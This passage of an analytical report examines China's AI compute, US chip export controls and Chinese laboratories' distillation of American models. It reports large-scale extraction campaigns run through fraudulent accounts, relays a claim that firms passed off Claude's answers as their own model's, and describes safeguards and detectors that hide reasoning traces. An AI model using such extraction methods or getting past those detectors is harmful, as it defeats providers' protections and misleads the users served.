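| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | Reported cases and a simulation |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | Company reports |
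| Capacity rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | Known projects, tender documents and a simulation |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

Legal chip imports are the best-documented source of China's AI compute, because the sellers are public companies. Nearly half of the legally imported compute comes from about 1.5 million H20 chips, which Nvidia could sell to China until April 2025.

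ChinaTalk estimated smuggling by assigning a range of plausible values to each unknown, drawing values at random 200,000 times and taking the median. The result depends heavily on which cases become public. When news broke of a plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China, the median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median of 660,000 H100e for all smuggling through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch has also compared customs records and found that China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

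Rented capacity is the largest and least certain of the four sources of Chinese compute. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud providers how much of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would answer. The blog post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper bound is more than three times ChinaTalk's estimate for all four sources combined. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the available data on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China discloses little.

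A second ChinaTalk article instead estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need for their work, and also arrived at 2.8 million. The two authors did not compare their estimates until they had finished. The agreement is only weak confirmation, since the second author relied on a lot of guesswork and accepts that both estimates could be wrong by similar amounts.

ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million H100e is about 14 per cent of the roughly 20 million that leading chip designers had sold worldwide. In October 2026 Epoch gave China a smaller share, about 10 per cent of the AI compute delivered since 2022, against 72 per cent for the United States. Most of the difference comes from chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which Epoch assigns to the country where the chips are. Without those chips, ChinaTalk's figure falls to 1.8 million, or 9 per cent. The American advantage is therefore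 about 7 to 1 by location, and closer to 5 to 1 if rented chips are assigned to the country whose companies use them.

American companies also have much larger individual data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. This is 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

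### A worked estimate for Huawei

These figures describe chips already delivered. How the ratio changes will depend on new production, above all by Huawei, whose Ascend chips make up more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made compute in ChinaTalk's count. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, does most of the manufacturing. It prints many identical "dies", the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, on each wafer, and the share that work is called the yield.

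SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, conservatively estimated SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It thought Ascend production would need at most 20,000 wafers a month, or 240,000 a year. The current chip, the Ascend 950, uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, and a standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 143 dies of that size.

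Yield falls steeply as dies get larger, because a bigger die is more likely to contain a defect. If D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die, the yield is roughly

Y = e^(−D × A).

Epoch AI illustrates this with a phone chip of 137 square millimetres and an assumed yield of 70 per cent. The same density of defects gives a yield of about 35 per cent for a 400-square-millimetre die and 18 per cent for one of 665, the size in Huawei's previous chip, the 910C. This is probably why Huawei made the dies smaller. If a fifth of the finished chips then fail during packaging, as Epoch assumes for the 910C, a year's production is

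240,000 wafers × 143 dies × 0.35 ÷ 2 dies per chip × 0.8 ≈ 4.8 million chips.

Each Ascend 950 is about half as fast as an H100, so this comes to 2.4 million H100 equivalents. The total is proportional to the yield, so a 20 per cent yield would give about 1.4 million and a 50 per cent yield about 3.4 million.

But Huawei cannot finish 4.8 million chips, because each one also needs memory. The best AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies placed right beside the calculating dies. China makes little of it, and American export controls have barred foreign suppliers from selling it to China since the turn of 2025. Epoch therefore bases its estimate on memory, and arrives at 1.5 million Ascend chips for 2026:

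- 750,000 use a slower type of memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity.
- 430,000 are older 910Cs, which rely on a stockpile of Samsung HBM from 2024 and on HBM smuggled in 2025.
- 240,000 use Chinese HBM, mostly from the memory maker CXMT.
- 80,000 use HBM smuggled in 2026.

ChinaTalk's figures imply that each 910C is worth 0.77 H100e. If each 950 counts as 0.5 H100e, the total is about 870,000 H100e, close to Epoch's figure of 880,000. Epoch expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100e in the same year. Different assumptions about memory give the following estimates of Huawei's output.

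| Memory available | Ascend chips | H100e | Share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's median estimate | 1.5 million | 880,000 | 3.8% |
| No stockpiled or smuggled HBM | 990,000 | 500,000 | 2.2% |
| Chinese HBM only | 240,000 | 120,000 | 0.5% |
| Four times as much Chinese HBM | 2.2 million | 1.2 million | 5.4% |

In the last row, Epoch assumes that CXMT reaches each year's forecast capacity only at the end of that year, and that a memory wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Together, these assumptions cut the estimated 2026 output from Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. SMIC's yield hardly matters while memory is so scarce. On the figures above, the yield would have to fall to about 11 per cent before SMIC's wafers limited output more than memory does.

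Epoch's median estimate is that Huawei will ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, which matches what the company expects, according to the Wall Street Journal. Epoch's figure of 800,000 for 2025 is almost the same as a SemiAnalysis projection. The chips shipped in both years rely heavily on foreign parts. According to The Decoder, Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million dies made by the Taiwanese company TSMC, in breach of the export controls. RAND estimated that these were equivalent to about a million H100s. Growth in Ascend shipments since 2024 therefore overstates how much China's own factories have improved.

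Once the stockpiles are gone and Huawei has only Chinese HBM, Epoch expects it to reach about a million H100e a year by 2028, which is 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Smuggling in ten times the Chinese supply of HBM, an implausible amount worth over $40 billion, would raise that to only 11 per cent. Memory should then become less of an obstacle and the chips themselves more of one. SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, and Epoch doubts that China will have its own before 2030. SMIC is also slow. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that it takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, against about three months for similar chips at TSMC.

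### Official totals in EFLOPS

Chinese officials publish a single number for the country's "intelligent computing" capacity, meaning computing power for AI rather than ordinary servers. They give it in EFLOPS (1 EFLOPS is 10^18 calculations a second). *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) quotes 788 EFLOPS for June 2025. A reader's comment below the first ChinaTalk article cites a government speech that gave 1,590 for the end of that year. A July 2026 headline in CRI's *चीन में एआई तकनीक का तेज विकास* (2026), from the Hindi service of China's state broadcaster, gives 2,185.

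An H100 performs about 989 trillion calculations a second on 16-bit numbers, so 1,590 EFLOPS would equal about 1.6 million H100s, and 2,185 EFLOPS about 2.2 million. The first figure looks close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China, but this may be a coincidence. The calculation assumes 16-bit numbers, the format given for the June 2025 total, but the later headline doesn't specify one. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so if officials used that format, 1,590 EFLOPS would equal only 800,000 H100s.

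Western estimates and official totals also cover different chips. Western analysts add up deliveries of particular AI chips, and ChinaTalk does not subtract those that have since worn out. An official total for capacity in China leaves out chips rented in Malaysia and may miss smuggled chips, whose owners have good reason not to report them. It may also include older processors that Western counts ignore.

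The official total's rate of growth is another reason for caution. From June to December 2025 it rose by 802 EFLOPS, or about 810,000 H100e in the 16-bit format. Huawei's 800,000 chips for the whole year equal at most about 610,000 H100e, and Nvidia's legal sales to China had largely ended in the spring. The research firm IDC had expected a total of only 1,037 EFLOPS by December. Smuggled chips and smaller Chinese manufacturers may explain part of the difference, but officials may also have started counting more facilities. The totals are reasonable evidence that Chinese capacity is growing fast, but dividing them by a Western estimate of American compute would not give a meaningful ratio.

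### Export controls and the H200

US export controls on chips have had gaps from the start. RAND describes how the 2022 limits let Nvidia sell slightly modified chips, the A800 and H800, which made DeepSeek's rise possible. Chinese firms also learned months ahead that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would be restricted, and bought enough for several years.

Nvidia has exported far fewer H200 chips than it applied to sell. Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that Nvidia and its competitor AMD applied to sell more than 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved 879,868, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Two months later, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports"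 of the H200 so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

By then, Beijing also had to approve imports of the chips. In August it allowed the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, case by case. But most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 by November, Financial Express reports. Nvidia recorded $2.4 billion of sales of licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and then stopped shipping them.

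An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so the chips Washington approved were about equal to Huawei's output for 2026, measured in H100 equivalents. The 600,000 waiting in Hong Kong were equal to about two-thirds of that output. Beijing is therefore responsible for some of the shortage that Chinese developers complain about. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, says China had largely refused the chips even before Nvidia stopped sending them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

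The US remote-access rule of November 2026 could matter more, because rented capacity makes up over a third of ChinaTalk's total. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued the rule, says it should stop companies from getting around existing controls through data centres in third countries (BIS 2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the rule also covers access through intermediaries and chips already installed abroad if their owner starts using them to serve Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the rule makes it harder for foreign factories to produce advanced chips for designers without American approval.

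According to The Vanguard USA, the rule does not require a licence for computing used by recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users. Enforcement depends on data centres finding out who ultimately owns their customers. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion of data-centre revenue in the following year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expected no effect on total revenue because other customers are waiting for the same chips. If both are right, a large amount of compute will go to buyers who do not serve Chinese companies.

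### Spending

American companies spend far more on AI than Chinese ones, though the published figures are hard to compare. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, and later raised their plans. In mid-2025, RAND put private AI investment by Chinese technology companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, at tens of billions of dollars. RAND's figure is a rough total for the industry, whereas the American figure covers four companies and one year. Even so, American spending is probably about ten times Chinese spending, or more.

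Announced spending can also differ from actual spending. RAND's American example is Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, at "$100–500 billion", a range too wide to give much indication of actual spending. The figures for Horinger, in China, also cover both existing and future construction. Epoch estimates from satellite images and company disclosures that the existing site cost $6.4 billion, and it projects a cost of $13.3 billion by early 2028. One unconfirmed report has the campus growing to 50 buildings.

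The same money also buys less computing power in China. Epoch assumes that the best version of the Ascend 950 costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, the Nvidia chip provides about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, though both chips can move the same amount of data per dollar. Alibaba and Tencent have both suggested that they cannot get enough chips at any price, and a company in that position will not catch up by increasing its budget.

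State funds are small compared with the American totals. The $8.2 billion fund for start-ups would pay for about one and a quarter data centres like Horinger. But the state also pays for things that private companies might neglect. RAND lists a national network that pools computing power from public and private data centres. It also lists support for Denglin Technology and Moore Threads, which are developing alternatives to CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI developers rely on. Local governments also provide investment funds, industrial parks and grants to attract talent.

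The official totals can be misleading because chips scattered across many small users, a distribution RAND criticises as wasteful, add to national capacity without helping any laboratory train a large model. Chinese developers also have less income of their own to invest. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

Continued spending despite these obstacles is good evidence of commitment, but it doesn't show that China's pace does not depend on US policy. Chinese companies have been buying smuggled chips and renting American ones abroad, which they would have less reason to do if Chinese chips met their needs.

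### Whether the controls slow China or help its chip industry

Supporters of the controls point to total output. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. It also claims that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's. Epoch's figures do not support this, because a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be almost four times Nvidia's. But Epoch agrees that the controls limit both how many chips Huawei can make and how good each one is.

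The difficulty of using Huawei's chips also supports this view. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. In mid-2025 RAND counted fewer than ten models trained on Huawei hardware.

Critics answer that the controls have given Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Jensen Huang made this argument for years as Nvidia's chief executive, though he also had a commercial interest in selling chips to China. He says Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has since fallen to zero, and by April 2026 Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of computing power, at least on paper. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, although Tom's Hardware notes that it competes with Huawei for SMIC's wafers. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting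 Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones.

In the summer of 2025 a Huawei executive claimed that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American curbs, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. The warnings from Tencent and Alibaba more than a year later make that hard to believe.

Critics also argue that a shortage of chips has led Chinese laboratories to use them more efficiently. Brookings describes how DeepSeek and Moonshot have cut the computing and memory their models need, for instance by storing numbers in 4 bits. This is a real achievement, but the laboratories publish many of their methods, and American companies can apply them to many more chips.

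The two positions are partly compatible. A protected market can help Huawei grow even while Chinese laboratories as a whole have less compute than they would have had with free access to Nvidia. For 2026 the loss looks larger than the gain, since three million H200s would have provided more than three times as much compute as Huawei's output. But this assumes Beijing would have let them all in, and it kept out most of a much smaller number. Beijing's import limits now protect Chinese chipmakers whether or not Washington keeps its export controls, so lifting those controls might not win the market back for Nvidia.

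In the longer term, the answer depends on whether Huawei's chips become good enough to train the best models. Epoch says this could happen if Chinese laboratories that have to use Ascend chips find faults in Huawei's software, Huawei fixes them, and more laboratories switch. It thinks this process has barely begun and that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

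## How much Chinese progress depends on American models

Chinese laboratories make up for their shortage of compute partly with their own talent and efficient methods, and partly by learning from American models. The more they rely on American models, the more US policy could slow their progress, because that progress then depends on what American companies release and who can use it.

80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* argues that China is keeping up but could not do so without American help. Specialists broadly agree that American models help Chinese laboratories, but disagree about whether that help adds a few weeks of progress or more than six months.

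### Channels of fast following

According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a laboratory that is short of compute can keep up with richer rivals by inventing better methods, reproducing the rivals' methods, or using the rivals' models to improve its own. Of these three, only invention can by itself take the laboratory past the frontier, because the other two depend on what rivals have already done.

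Reproducing a method can be quick even when the inventor publishes little. A small academic team came close to matching AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning model", which works through a problem at length before answering, several laboratories followed within months. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations and, speculatively, that training o1 took 4 × 10^25. A laboratory that already knows a method works can avoid many failed experiments.

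American companies also influence what Chinese laboratories attempt. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a source who said that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT in 2022. Restricting access to American models would not stop this influence, since a public demonstration is enough to produce it.

### How distillation works in training

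A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. In the original form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, a "student" model learns to match the "teacher" model's probabilities. American companies do not give customers enough of these probabilities, so Chinese laboratories have to use a simpler method. They collect the teacher's answers and train the student to predict them, as Nathan Lambert, who works on the open-weight Olmo models, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

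For a prompt x and an answer with the tokens y₁ to yₙ, training changes the student's parameters to reduce

L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)],

where p is the probability that the student gives to each token in the teacher's answer. L gets smaller as the student becomes more likely to write the same answer. Developers train models on web pages in much the same way, but a strong model's answers contain more of the skills they want.

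The most useful answers include the teacher model's "reasoning trace", the working it writes out before its final answer. A laboratory can also use the teacher to grade the student model's work, write practice tasks or clean up existing data. Lambert says most distillation is harmless data processing of this last kind.

American developers rely on reinforcement learning (RL) to produce the skills in those traces. In RL, a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American firms now use more than half of their compute on RL-related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A laboratory that distils can start from the results, but it still needs its own RL to build the best models, because a model has to learn from its own attempts. Lambert points out that generating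 those attempts takes most of the compute.

### What Anthropic and the US government have disclosed

Anthropic published the first detailed figures on alleged distillation by Chinese companies on 23 February 2026. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. OpenAI and Google also published accounts of distillation in 2026, which Toner (2026) cites in testimony to the US Senate.

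Anthropic says it identified the companies from IP addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms that had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic noticed. After Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

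On 10 September, Anthropic released a much larger set of figures. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) says they covered at least seven Chinese companies: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. The main counts from the two disclosures are below.

| Disclosure | Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million | not stated |
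| February 2026 | Moonshot | over 3.4 million | not stated |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | not stated |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| September 2026 | Z.ai | over 3.4 million | June to July |

The September counts in the table add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than 11 times the February total. Some of the increase may come from better detection. Alibaba accounts for about four-fifths of the September total, and Anthropic says it used Claude's reasoning traces to train three generations of its Qwen models. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that Anthropic treats this as one campaign because the 3,500 or more accounts all sent the same fixed instruction.

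Chinese laboratories did not use every exchange with American models as training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, and that Moonshot showed customers Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them. ChinaTalk reports that Xiaomi harvested customers' coding sessions. Alibaba also used Claude to build training software and research new model designs, so an American model can speed up a Chinese laboratory's work even if the laboratory never trains on its answers.

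Two days before Anthropic's September report, the NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these companies have distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. The White House also said Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, according to Chris McGuire in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

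The agencies list GPT-5 among the 12 American models that they say DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1. However, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. GPT-5's answers may have gone into later updates of DeepSeek's models, but they cannot have contributed to the original R1, which surprised investors in January 2025.

### The accusers' interests and the Chinese replies

These accusations all come from competitors of the Chinese companies or from a rival government, and they rest on records that outsiders cannot inspect. Anthropic also has a policy aim, because it supports export controls and argues that people mistake distilled capabilities for proof that the controls have failed. In a June letter to two senators, it asked Congress to penalise laboratories that distil and to close loopholes in the chip rules. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits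 over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* notes that music publishers are suing Anthropic for training Claude on their lyrics without a licence, and that the company defends the training as fair use.

Some of the evidence for distillation comes from sources other than the accusers. Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, though a model could also learn to misidentify itself from web pages that quote American chatbots. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models, which would make little sense if Americans had invented the claim that Chinese companies distill Claude. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, which AI Under Heaven cites, Zhang said that distillation merely reproduces what Claude can already do and makes it hard to overtake the leader.

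Chinese replies have mostly defended distillation as normal practice and questioned the accusers' motives. In the state-run Global Times, Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, calls distillation a widely used technique and accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" to preserve its lead (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026). A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that they and Microsoft set up to work on safety. Beijing has rejected the claims and threatened "countermeasures" if Washington uses them to contain Chinese developers (Tom's Hardware, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026).

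Tian is right that the technique is common. American academics and open-model developers also train on other companies' models, and the American company Thinking Machines reportedly used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to produce early training data for its Inkling model. This weakens the moral case against the Chinese companies, but the technique could still account for much of their progress.

### The Institute for Progress estimate

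The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has tried to express the benefit of distillation in months. ChinaTalk, which calls this the best work on the question so far, describes the calculation:

1. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, including compute that the Chinese laboratories rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, this advantage should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months.
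3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months.

The remaining 6.5 months are close to the average lag of seven months that Epoch has measured.

IFP's ratio of 16 to 1 is much higher than the ratio of 5 or 7 to 1 for the two countries, probably because national totals include a great deal of compute that the leading laboratories do not control. Its choice matters because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the previous one. If the expected lead grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio R, IFP's figures imply

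lead in months = 13 × log R / log 16.

Each doubling of the ratio then adds 3.25 months, so 6.5 months is two doublings. Distillation would therefore have to make Chinese compute four times as effective. The next table applies the same formula to other ratios and subtracts the measured seven-month lag from each result.

| American advantage in compute | Expected lead (months) | Months left for distillation to explain |
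|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 to 1 | 9.1 | 2.1 |
| 10 to 1 | 10.8 | 3.8 |
| 16 to 1 | 13.0 | 6.0 |

Epoch uses a ratio of about ten for the compute gap between American and Chinese laboratories, which would make distillation worth less than four months of progress. It also found that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Alibaba and ByteDance have more compute than those start-ups, so the ratio depends on which Chinese companies are included.

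The second assumption is that compute will keep turning into capability at the same rate, and that laboratories in both countries use it equally well. If Chinese laboratories are more efficient, some of the months that IFP attributes to distillation are due to their own methods.

IFP based the third figure, the value of distillation, on scarce evidence that included DeepSeek's experiments with R1. DeepSeek trained small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on R1's answers. One small model improved from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples. A model with 32 billion parameters trained this way scored 94.3 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 62.1 per cent on GPQA Diamond, compared with 97.3 and 71.5 per cent for R1.

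An analyst can convert such results into months by first estimating how much more compute an ordinary model would need for the same score. Epoch did this first step and found that an ordinary model would need several times as much compute to match a distilled model on GPQA Diamond, but multiple orders of magnitude more on MATH. On IFP's scale, a fourfold difference in compute corresponds to 6.5 months and a hundredfold difference to almost 22 months, so the result depends heavily on the choice of test.

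Broader evidence points towards the lower end. The Olmo 3 model beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Epoch treats that as an upper bound on distillation's contribution, because the developers used other improvements too. A sixfold saving would equal about eight months on IFP's scale. Epoch guesses that distillation cuts the compute a laboratory needs by a factor of several but less than ten, which is compatible with IFP's factor of four.

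DeepSeek's experiments also differ from a Chinese company's distillation of Claude. DeepSeek owned the teacher model, R1, and could see all of its reasoning, and the student models were much weaker than R1. A large model such as Kimi K3 already has many of Claude's skills, so it probably has less to gain. But Chinese companies can collect data on the skills in which their models are weakest.

IFP's result closely matches the measured lag, but this is only modest support because errors in the three figures could cancel out. ChinaTalk adds two months to the lag because American companies hold finished models back for longer than Chinese companies do. If the true lag is nine months, all kinds of fast following together have shortened IFP's expected 13-month lead by only four months. ChinaTalk nevertheless suspects that fast following shortens the lead by more than 6.5 months, because Chinese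 laboratories also gain from cheaper data and published ideas. Both adjustments can be correct only if the American advantage in compute would by itself produce a lead of well over 13 months.

Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington reached a result similar to IFP's. He estimates that China's lag, which Hindustan Times puts at three to six months, could almost double without distillation.

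### Lambert's case for a smaller effect

Lambert does not think distillation is a crucial factor in the later stages of Chinese models' training, and he doubts that anyone can easily measure its effect as a number of months. He thinks the benefit is very uneven. It can be large where a laboratory lacks a good training process of its own for a skill, but small or even negative elsewhere, because a student model sometimes gets worse after training on a particular teacher model's answers, so a Chinese laboratory has to do research to find out which data help.

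The amount of data also differs greatly between companies. Lambert judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report would have a negligible effect on its next model. DeepSeek's own R1 experiment used more than five times as many examples. He estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot together obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, and thought this could meaningfully improve a model.

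His article appeared before the September disclosures. On the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, at least 75 times as many as the 20 billion in the comparable dataset for Olmo 3. This volume weakens his argument that the known campaigns were fairly small, though much of the data may be repetitive. His point about the need for RL still holds.

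Lambert also rejects the idea that a distilled model can never overtake the model it learned from. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Claude Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled Opus well. He thinks Chinese models are unlikely to pass the best American models this way, but that they could if the release dates are favourable.

Dependence may also vary from company to company. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that start-ups distil because they lack good data, whereas the large technology groups have data from their other businesses. It noted that Anthropic had not caught any of the large groups distilling. Anthropic has since attributed the largest distillation campaign it has identified to Alibaba, so having plenty of data evidently does not remove the incentive to distil. ByteDance appears on neither the agencies' list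 nor Anthropic's. If its models keep pace under Zhang's ban, that would be good evidence that a well-funded Chinese laboratory can manage without distillation.

### Chinese technical originality

Chinese researchers have made advances of their own, especially in efficiency. One well-known example is DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA). A model keeps a record of the earlier text in memory as it writes, and MLA compresses that record so that the same chips can serve more users or handle longer texts.

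DeepSeek's second method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes RL cheaper. The model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt i with reward rᵢ receives the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of all rewards) / standard deviation of all rewards.

If a success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, and two of eight attempts succeed, each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The standard method before GRPO used a second model to predict how well an attempt would go, which took extra memory and compute.

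In written testimony to a congressional committee, the analyst Kyle Chan argued that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and does not fully explain Chinese progress. He pointed to technical reports that American researchers recognise as original, and to the large Chinese presence at NeurIPS, the main AI research conference. By that measure, more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin. But this includes people working in the United States, and Epoch says the vast majority of Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

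Epoch sees no reason to expect laboratories with little compute to innovate faster than those with plenty. A shortage of compute encourages laboratories to take risks on efficient designs, but they also need compute to test ideas, and AI companies use most of their compute for experiments. Richer companies can also pay researchers more. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The Transformer design behind today's language models, the laws that relate performance to compute, and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI.

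American companies can also use published methods such as MLA and GRPO, so Chinese inventions improve Chinese models without doing much to close the gap with American ones.

This matters less for the claim about independence than for the race. A method such as GRPO would still work if American companies released nothing new, and the engineers who developed it would still be in China. But in July 2024 Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, warned that China "will forever be a follower" if it kept imitating.

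Laboratories that copy methods still need to run experiments. Epoch found that MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. Even a laboratory that understood a new American method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, and American laboratories would continue to advance during that time.

### How far new safeguards have cut distillation

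Anthropic and OpenAI have recently made distillation much harder. Both companies hide their models' full reasoning and use automatic detectors to flag attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. Anthropic now also charges for some requests that Claude refuses, which makes failed attempts expensive. Anthropic's measures might cost it 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue.

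These are the companies' own measurements, and Anthropic expects attackers to get past the safeguards eventually. Some skills are also harder to protect than others. A developer can hide how a model solved a mathematics problem, but it has to give customers the code they pay for.

Cutting the data by 99 per cent could reduce the benefit by much less. One per cent of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would still contain 15 to 38 billion tokens on Lambert's assumption, and Epoch estimates that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion. The quality of the remaining data may therefore matter more than the quantity, and answers without reasoning traces are less useful.

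If distillation is worth as much as IFP estimates, Chinese models should gradually fall further behind while the safeguards hold. The change would take months to show because laboratories can keep using the data they already have. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, DeepSeek is struggling with the new restrictions, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. Washington tightened the rules on renting chips at almost the same time, so a longer lag in 2027 would not by itself show how much was due to losing American models' answers.

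## What Chinese leaders and companies say and do about the pace of AI

Shortages of chips and of answers from American models limit how fast Chinese laboratories can develop AI. Outsiders try to judge how fast the government and the companies want to go by studying plans, speeches, budgets, rules and diplomacy, most of which Chinese officials produce for audiences other than foreign analysts.

### How official sources can mislead

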